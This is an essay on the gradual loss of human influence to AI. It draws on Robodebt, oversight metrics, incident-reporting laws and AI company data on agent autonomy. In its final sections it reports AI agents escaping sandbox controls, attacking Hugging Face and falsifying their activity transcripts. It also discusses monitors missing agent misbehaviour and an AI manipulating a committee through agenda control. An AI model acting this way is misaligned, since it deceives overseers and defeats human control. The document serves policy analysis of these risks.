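A court that stops hiring junior lawyers because a model does their work will have nobody to promote to judge fifteen years later. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this pattern anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and students stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, sometimes well before AI can do the job, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the handover more likely. Meanwhile, the companies that profit from the new arrangement gain money and influence they can use to defend it.

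Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that governments focus on visible crises. Each emergency draws analysts and money away from slower problems, until no one at an institution can study them. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are weak predictions. The more interesting result is that the right to object delays the loss in this model but does not prevent it.

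Governments sometimes switch automated systems off. Australia began suspending some of its most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients more than two years ago because of IT errors and failures to apply the law properly. This doesn't show that a government could as easily stop using AI to decide claims, because it would need people who can decide them instead, while stopping penalties requires no extra staff. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the Australian penalties were due to return in late October 2026. The government promised IT changes and better training, but advocates said it had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

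An example with invented numbers shows why timing matters. Suppose people make 90% of a department's decisions today, and their share falls by 6 percentage points a year. Below 40%, the department has too few experienced staff to take back decisions from AI. It reaches that point in about 8.3 years. Reform takes three years once the problem is on the political agenda, and the decline continues until the reform takes effect, so the problem has to reach the agenda within about 5.3 years.

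Suppose complaints take hold only when the human share has fallen to 50%. That happens after 40 ÷ 6, or about 6.7 years, so the reform arrives after 9.7 years, more than a year too late. If a government survey reveals the problem in year 2, the reform arrives in year 5, when people still make 60% of the decisions.

| What happens | Problem gets attention | Reform takes effect | Human share by then | In time? |
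|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints, three-year reform | Year 6.7 | Year 9.7 | 32% | No |
| Survey, three-year reform | Year 2 | Year 5 | 60% | Yes |
| Complaints, one-year reform | Year 6.7 | Year 7.7 | 44% | Yes |
| Survey that everyone ignores, then complaints and a three-year reform | Year 6.7 | Year 9.7 | 32% | No |

In the third row, waiting for complaints works. Complaints are enough in this example whenever a reform takes less than 20 months, so a government that doubted its ability to monitor could work on acting faster instead. Slower change also helps. If the human share fell by 3 points a year, complaints would take hold after 13.3 years and a three-year reform would be in place after 16.3 years, just before the point of no return at 16.7 years. This is one reason the dispute over how fast institutions will adopt AI matters for the choice between monitoring and waiting for complaints.

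The last row shows that a survey helps only if someone acts on it. Politicians respond less to survey results than to a crowd of angry voters, but starting early leaves some time for a slower response. Even if the resulting reform took six years, twice the usual time, it would arrive in year 8, four months before the deadline.

The example assumes a sharp point of no return and a decline that would not stop by itself. Nobody knows whether either is true of real institutions. If the human share were going to settle at 55% anyway, the survey would have led to an unnecessary reform. The case for looking before anyone complains is therefore strongest where decisions are passing to AI quickly, reform is slow and the skills are hard to rebuild.

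### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard test for both proactive monitoring and complaints. The government programme used an automated calculation, much simpler than modern AI, to demand money back from people who had received welfare payments. Complaints should have worked well against it, because the harm was concentrated. Each victim received a demand for money, and almost all of them were unhappy about it.

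The calculation divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, claimed benefits for the second half and truthfully reported no income for those months. The calculation would assign $1,000 to every fortnight, so the person would appear to have hidden $13,000. Anyone who could not prove otherwise had to repay benefits.

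Australia's robodebt scheme began in 2015. By the end of 2016 critics were attacking its accuracy and suggesting that it might be unlawful, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). In 2017 a tribunal that reviews government decisions found that the government could not legally enforce the debts. The department neither changed its method nor appealed. An appeal would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains, so the department avoided wider attention by accepting defeat in individual cases. The official who ran its internal reviews later admitted that she had never read a key ruling on the scheme, as The New Daily reported in *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

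In this case people noticed the harm, traced it to its cause, complained and persuaded an independent body that they were right. Their complaints failed because the department did not act on them. A complaint about a slow loss of influence would also depend on the government acting on it, and the earlier steps would be much harder.

Proactive oversight failed too. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry on the office's own initiative. The inquiry followed public criticism, so it was not purely proactive, but it examined the whole scheme rather than one person's debt. In April it concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with legislation and policy. The department, which had paused the scheme in January, restarted it. The scheme ran for more than two more years, until the government's Solicitor-General advised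 in September 2019 that parts of the method did not comply with social security law.

The Ombudsman's inquiry failed partly because it relied on the people under investigation for its evidence. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had earlier reported that she did not mention the 2014 advice at a meeting in January 2017, and that when the Ombudsman did receive the advice, it came with the false explanation that officials had since changed the scheme. An inspector who depends on officials in this way learns little more than a compelled report would reveal.

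The royal commission found that the acting Ombudsman also took none of the possible steps to settle the main question, whether the scheme was legal. In the commission's view, the published report then gave the scheme's defenders "a shield against criticism" from advocates, journalists and political opponents, as The Canberra Times reported in *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public servant*. This is worse than the ignored survey in the worked example, which gained nothing, because a patrol that wrongly reports that all is well makes later complaints easier to dismiss. According to a document from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the royal commissioner found the failure of such checks and balances as disheartening as the dishonesty.

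One of the people the scheme had pursued helped to end it by taking the government to the Federal Court, which found the debt unlawful in late 2019. Supporters of relying on complaints can fairly count this as a success, but a very slow one. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by political opponents of the government that had run the scheme, says that ministers had dismissed or ignored warnings for almost five years. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The Canberra Times.

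The delay caused harm, but the government could still undo much of it. It cancelled the debts and promised to repay the money. The royal commission made 57 recommendations, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had carried out the ones about how agencies should respond to the Ombudsman. Compensation took longer. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes plans to exempt payments to about 125,000 victims from tax. Cancelling a debt takes a decision and some money, but if the department had spent those years losing the staff who knew how to assess a claim by hand, a court order could not have brought them back.

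## Whether loss of human influence can be measured

The Ombudsman who examined Robodebt could have asked whether the scheme was legal. An inspector looking for a slow loss of human influence could seldom use that test, because handing a decision to an AI system rarely breaks a law. The inspector would need an indicator, a regularly measured quantity that changes when people's choices come to matter less. Researchers have proposed many indicators since 2025, and AI companies have begun to publish some of their own. Most track how much work people give to AI, which is much easier to observe than how much influence people keep.

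### Indicators for the economy, culture and politics

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes indicators for each of the three systems it discusses. Governments already collect a few of them, though usually for other reasons.

| Proposed indicator | Who collects it now |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | Statistical offices, in the national accounts |
| AI's share of national income, separate from labour and capital | Nobody; the accounts have no such category |
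| Share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make | Nobody |
| Money that AI systems spend without supervision | Nobody, though payment companies may hold some of the data |
| Wealth in AI-heavy industries compared with human-centred ones | Statistical offices publish wages and profits by industry, but not by reliance on AI |
| Share of popular content that comes mainly from AI | Researchers, in occasional estimates |
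| How many people have relationships with AI systems, and how deep these are | Pollsters and AI companies, occasionally |
| AI's ability to persuade people or move them emotionally | AI companies and some government institutes, in tests |
| Complexity of legislation | Academics, from published laws |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Some governments keep public registers of algorithms, with gaps around security |
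| Whether voting and other democratic mechanisms change outcomes | Academics, by comparing opinion polls with later policy |

The best-recorded indicator, labour's share of income, is ambiguous. It can fall because of foreign competition or weaker unions, and it may fall only after firms have replaced their staff. Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law, but tax codes were hard to read long before AI. No statistical office publishes the indicators closest to actual influence, such as who makes corporate decisions and whether votes change policy.

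Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the deeper difficulty that measures of human influence have no external reference point. Someone who builds a thermometer can check it in ice water, but no one can check a measure of influence against a society where people are known to hold exactly 40% of it. The researchers also want to track how changes in one system affect another, for instance through AI's part in lobbying. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers such indicators across the economy, culture and society.

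Official surveys measure business use of AI more directly. The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses about it every two weeks, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes yearly figures for firms with at least ten employees. These surveys can show how fast AI is spreading and in which industries. But they count a firm as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or an AI system sets every price. The Census Bureau also broadened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, which raises the count even if no firm changes what it does.

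Some researchers look at jobs instead of firms. O\*NET, a US government database, describes the tasks and skills in about 1,000 occupations. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviews ways of adding an index of AI's impact to it. Anthropic matched its own usage data to jobs and found that 49% of jobs could use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). In about half of the conversations, people handed over a whole task, and in the rest they worked on it with the AI. That split is closer to a measure of delegation than a yes-or-no survey answer is, but it comes from one company's customers.

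A statistical office could come closer to measuring human influence by changing the questions it asks firms. It could ask whether an AI system can commit the firm's money without a person's approval, or whether the firm could still do the system's work if the system were unavailable for a month.

### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the US research organisation RAND, base their model on decisions instead of economic output. The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a single decision. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution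 of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

In a five-seat committee that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as the committee gives seats to AI systems.

| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
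|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, people still hold a majority of the seats, but only one all-human coalition remains, and it needs all three people to agree. With three AI members, the AI systems can decide alone. After the first two changes, the human share of seats falls from 100% to 60%, while the number of all-human coalitions falls by 90%. A monitor who counted coalitions would have a stronger warning before people lost their majority than one who counted seats.

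The table treats each AI member as an independent voter, which would be misleading if they were copies of one model. Suppose the two AI members always vote alike and each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way. The AI pair then decides every vote except when the three people are unanimous, so it decides three-quarters of votes with two-fifths of the seats. A monitor would need to know which models the AI members run on as well as how many seats they have.

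Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose influence. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If the committee abolished two seats and let software do their work, the minimal coalitions would shrink from three members to two, because any two of the remaining three members could settle a vote. Another is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power, as in the table. The last is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach human decision-makers.

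The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Three AI members who always voted alike would bring the committee to that point, because no proposal could pass without them and no other vote would matter. A human dictator would also fit this description, so a monitor has to check who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions are left.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gave three reasons why people might be unable to leave such a state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The first reason follows from the definition, because a coalition that decides everything also decides whether to change the rules. The other two are predictions about institutions, and the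 mathematics doesn't show whether they are correct.

### An all-human committee with an AI secretary

Suppose people hold all five seats, but an AI system drafts every option and sets the order of the votes. All ten minimal coalitions consist only of people, so the count makes human influence look complete.

The committee must choose housing, a park or a school for a piece of land. Two members prefer housing, then the park, then the school. Two others prefer the park, then the school, then housing. The fifth prefers the school, then housing, then the park. In votes between two options, housing beats the park by three to two, the park beats the school by four to one, and the school beats housing by three to two. If the AI system puts two options to a first vote and holds back the third to face the winner, the third always wins. The system can therefore decide the result by setting the order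 of the votes, even though the five members cast every vote freely.

Preferences aren't usually circular like this. When a majority prefers one option to every other, the system could change the result only by leaving that option out. The members might then never learn that it existed, which is why Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible".

A monitor can partly correct for this by treating drafting as a separate decision and asking who is decisive at that stage. In this committee, that is the AI system alone. To do the same in a ministry, the monitor would have to follow each decision from first draft to signature. Few ministries have a written voting rule, so the monitor would also have to judge who could really have stopped a proposal, and two competent monitors might disagree. The model is most useful for courts, boards and councils, where the rules are written down.

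Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs that don't require counting coalitions: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions the system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

### How people supervise AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the most detailed data on delegation. Agents are AI systems that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Much of the study concerns Claude Code, an agent that writes software. The study's main unit is the turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

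| Measure | Earlier, or newer users | Later, or more experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets Claude act without approving each step | About 20%, under 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, around 10 sessions | About 9% |
| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | Under 25 minutes, late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, early January 2026 |
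| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff | 5.4, August 2025 | 3.3, December 2025 |

The second row suggests that people keep supervising the agent as they get used to it, though a monitor who saw only the first row might conclude that they stop. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Both changes could also have other causes. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may simply have changed a setting, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction.

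The longest turns are equally hard to interpret. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. An indicator can therefore change because different people are using the product, even if nobody changes how they use it. Interventions fell, but the staff may have had less to correct, because Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months.

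Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to have some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, which inflates these figures. Anthropic could not see whether customers' staff reviewed the work later, and any such review would raise the true figure.

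A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), separates planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it), which auto-approval figures combine. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made on average about 70% of the planning decisions and only 20% of the execution decisions. People who knew more about their subject delegated more. An expert's prompt set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's, and experts' sessions were more likely to succeed.

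The study is good evidence against treating delegation as a loss of influence, since an architect who lays no bricks still decides what the building looks like. For a monitor, the share of planning decisions that people make would be a better indicator than the number of actions they approve, and a fall from 70% to 40% would deserve an investigation. This share is easier to measure in software than in a ministry, because software sessions leave a full record and people can test the result. The study covers only interactive sessions, so it leaves out the work that agents do unattended.

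### Automation inside AI companies

AI companies have taken measurement further in their own research departments, where AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics centred on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If agents produce 1,000 changes a week that need careful review and staff review 600, the gap is 400. If the number of changes then doubles and better tools let staff review 900, the gap grows to 1,100 even though staff are reviewing more.

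Chan and colleagues think no single metric is enough. Greater use of AI for high-stakes decisions might be harmless, but it would be worrying if the number of defects in AI-generated work also rose. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting on AI's use in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert the research, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital.

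*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists more than 60 research tasks and rates the automation of each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective.

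Anthropic adopted this scale in September 2026 for *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers oversight of agents and allocation of computing power. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It had not reached level 5 on any of the work. To produce the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then studied how staff did them, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

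The oversight figures in the same report show that people see little of this activity. Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, and around 50 of them reach a human reviewer. The low blocking rate may mean either that agents seldom try anything dangerous or that the monitor misses it when they do.

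OpenAI reported similar data in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. Yet high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output, and people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that the easiest numbers to gather, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret. It also thinks the law should require companies to track their progress publicly.

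Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, criticize these figures on two grounds. First, none of them measures whether staff understand the work, since a task counts as supervised even if the person who approved it didn't understand it. Second, neither company has named a value at which it would slow down or stop. A government that received the data would therefore know the level of automation but not whether it was too high.

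Outside evaluators can check companies' figures, but the public may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company's internal data and staff. METR, a non-profit evaluator, could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Even with its access, METR could not narrow the estimate much further. Surveying employees is not an easy substitute. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such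 surveys.

### Use, approval and influence

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics fail to separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. It says that people who use AI to write all their code have not necessarily lost influence, and that many would welcome the help. Kulveit and colleagues list the same measurement problem among their open research questions.

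The post suggests adding other evidence to the usage figures, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job, their own reports of whether they feel in control, and tests of whether they can predict what the system will do. Interviews would catch things that usage data cannot, such as a planner accepting every recommendation because the department allows four minutes per case. Self-reports have a weakness, though, because users can approve of conversations that put their judgement at risk, as Sharma and co-authors found. An interviewer would learn more by asking when the planner last rejected a recommendation and what happened next.

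Counting human approvals isn't a reliable way to measure human influence either. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee governments' algorithms. It concluded from research on how people work with algorithms that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies may even do harm, because a human's approval makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame to a junior official.

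Override rates have a similar flaw, because a fall can mean either that the AI system has improved or that its supervisors are catching fewer of its mistakes. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 10% of cases and its supervisors catch 80% of them, so they override it in 8% of cases. A year later, the override rate is 1.6%. The system may now make mistakes in only 2% of cases, with supervisors still catching 80% of them, or it may make as many mistakes as before, with supervisors catching only 16%.

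A monitor can tell these apart by testing the supervisors. The forum post proposes sending them cases they should flag and checking whether they do. If they catch only eight of 50 planted errors, their review is largely a formality. A commenter on the post pointed out that such tests mostly find the failures testers expect, and that they miss institutional ones, such as a manager who ignores correct warnings for fear of legal liability.

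Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI companies, which test whether staff understand the research they are responsible for. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, call in the people responsible at short notice, and have them explain it without AI assistance. If the team can't explain it, work on that piece stops until they can. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if one piece of work in ten would fail, 22 audits would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in a hundred would fail, auditors would need about 230 audits for the same chance. No company has yet tried the method, and a string of passes could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit is too easy.

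Another test is a reversal drill, in which an institution takes a task back from AI to see whether it can still do the task itself. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess this capacity, including whether they still have the expertise. A benefits office could give one claim in fifty to staff who work without the AI system, and record how long they take and how often a reviewer finds mistakes. If the time per claim doubled over three years, the office would be losing the skills it would need to take the work back. The drill makes some claimants wait longer, but it keeps a few staff in practice.

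The most direct test is to change a human choice and see whether the outcome changes. This fits *Human empowerment in an AI society*, which defines disempowerment as a loss of causal influence over decisions and systems. A monitor could take 200 past cases, reverse the caseworker's recommendation in each, and run a copy of the rest of the process. If the final decision changed in 150 cases, the caseworkers had substantial influence, but if it changed in only six, they had little. The same method works for groups. For example, a monitor could change the answers in a public consultation and check whether the AI-written summary changes. The method works less well for rare decisions such as going to war, and it cannot measure influence over a whole culture.

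### Gaming

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. If a law required officials to override at least 5% of AI recommendations, they would probably meet the quota, but many of the overrides would be on trivial points. Requiring a human majority on every committee could produce committees whose members vote as the software advises. Christiano's worry about proxies also applies, since a government could meet its targets for human influence while people's actual influence declined.

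A company could make AI's role look smaller, without drawing much attention, by changing how it defines a task. Suppose AI leads 26 of a company's 100 research tasks, and each task counts equally. If the company splits ten of the tasks that people lead into five parts each, it has 140 tasks and AI's share drops to about 19%, although nobody has changed how they work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that the pressure to get around limits on AI will grow with the stakes, because a company gains more by evading a limit that costs it more money. Monitors can make evasion harder by using several indicators with different weaknesses, testing without notice, and planting new errors each time. They can also keep some measurements separate from enforcement, because a firm has less reason to mislead a statistical office that publishes only totals than a regulator that can fine it.

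### What a law would have to specify

These problems make it hard to write an enforceable duty to "monitor human influence." A legislature would have to settle at least six matters.

1. **Which decisions to cover.** A list might include benefit refusals, court rulings, military targeting and the release of new AI models. It would have to include the drafting of options, or agenda control would escape it.

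2. **What counts as a human decision.** A signature is too weak a test. The law could require that the person had enough time and information to decide otherwise, and that overseers check this with planted errors or reversed choices. Anthropic argues that it is too early to require particular habits, such as approving every action, and that the focus should be on whether people can monitor effectively and intervene. Its own data supports that, though as a seller of agents it also has an interest in flexible rules.

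3. **Who measures, and with what access.** Usage logs belong to companies, and coalition counts depend on knowing how an institution really works. The law would need to give monitors access to both, protect the privacy of the people in the records, and say what a company may redact.

4. **How often to measure, and how to sample.** A trend needs the same question at regular intervals. If a definition changes, the monitor should run the old and new versions side by side for a while, so that a change of wording doesn't look like a change in the world.

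5. **What happens when an indicator crosses a line.** Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Nobody knows where influence becomes too low to recover, so any number would be partly a political choice. It would be safer for a bad reading to trigger an investigation than an automatic ban, because the indicators are too crude to carry a penalty by themselves.

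6. **Who has to justify a new system.** Green proposes that an agency publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it as planned, and that it wait for public review and approval before using it. This would also give later monitors a baseline, a record of what people decided before the AI system arrived. Without a baseline, a monitor who finds people making 60% of a department's decisions can't tell whether that is a decline.

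## What incident and usage reports tell a government

A government that is not ready to write a measure of human influence into law can start with the easier step of requiring AI companies to report what goes wrong. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted such requirements. Almost all the reports required are about incidents, meaning single, dated events that usually involve some harm. Very few laws require anyone to report how much they use AI or what they have handed over to it, although that information would reveal more about a gradual loss of control.

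### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers. It defines these as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, whose usual business is fires, floods and earthquakes. The law recognises four kinds:

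1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

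"Catastrophic risk" has the same high threshold here as in the law's whistleblower clauses: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a federal agency that lawfully handed its decisions to AI, regardless of the harm that resulted.

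A company has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company may send more information later. Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel. The Office must review the companies' reports and may review the public's.

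Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This duty is closer to proactive monitoring. AI companies often use their strongest models internally well before release, so the summaries could give the state an early view of the risks. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, and the institute's recommendations to California find gaps in both regimes. LawAI points out that companies have to summarise only the assessments they chose to carry out, so they can limit what the state learns by looking less hard at their own risks.

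Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Amendments also removed the internal assessments from an earlier public disclosure requirement, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and relevant state agencies. From January 2027 it must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals.

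Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, which may not exceed $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much in about ten minutes. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it fails to.

Supporters see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, had recommended adverse event reporting to monitor AI's effects after release, since no safety policy prevents every bad outcome. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting arrangement, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right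 place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. By that standard, the law succeeds if the state receives the evidence, even if it never fines a company.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is close to SB 53 but has a shorter reporting deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments with legislators. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no company has yet had to file a report under it. The bill the legislature first passed would also have required companies to report a model acting without a user's request, if the episode gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law follows California's narrower text more closely.

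The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses benefit claims. Both rely on the same definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. An AI system's malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

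- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm reports that companies have criticised many of these terms as vague or undefined.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
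| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers | Providers of models "with systemic risk" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
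| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duty in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

Companies can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. It gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

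Article 73 has similar deadlines, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. Once it applies, it will come closer to covering gradual loss of control than anything in SB 53, because it includes fundamental rights. If a benefits office's AI system rejected claims in a way that broke EU discrimination law, the provider would have to report it even if nobody was physically harmed. But the provider would not have to report that the office's staff had forgotten how to decide claims themselves, as long as the system decided them lawfully.

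### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, about 1,200 AI agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and from each other. Around 700 of them took part in an attack that compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Some agents falsified the transcripts of their activity.

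*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said this incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, even though it is about as clear a case of AI agents escaping human control as a legislator could have imagined in 2025. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. A cyberattack without human oversight is the kind of conduct that can count as a catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category comes closest to fitting, because transcripts were falsified, but it applies only if the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks no developer can judge that with confidence.

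Another possible gap is that SB 53 covers only incidents involving a frontier model, defined as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. An unreleased internal model was mainly responsible for the intrusion, and public data do not show whether OpenAI used that much computing power to train it. As training methods improve, models below the threshold will become as capable as today's strongest ones, so the threshold will miss more of them each year.

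The European duty worked better, though partly by luck. OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but LawAI doubts that the Act's wording clearly required it to. Damage to property is the only listed harm that plausibly fits, and the Act seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but neither document binds a court.

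The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the internal model. However, agents running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on July 9, while the incident was under way. Sol's involvement gave the AI Office a much firmer claim to information about the whole event than it would have had if the internal model had acted alone.

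Two other incidents show how much reporting depends on the company. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June an Australian government health portal was breached, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported that incident. A regulator that counted reports would have recorded only one or two of the three incidents.

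After the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An executive order then directed state agencies to recommend amendments. In November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

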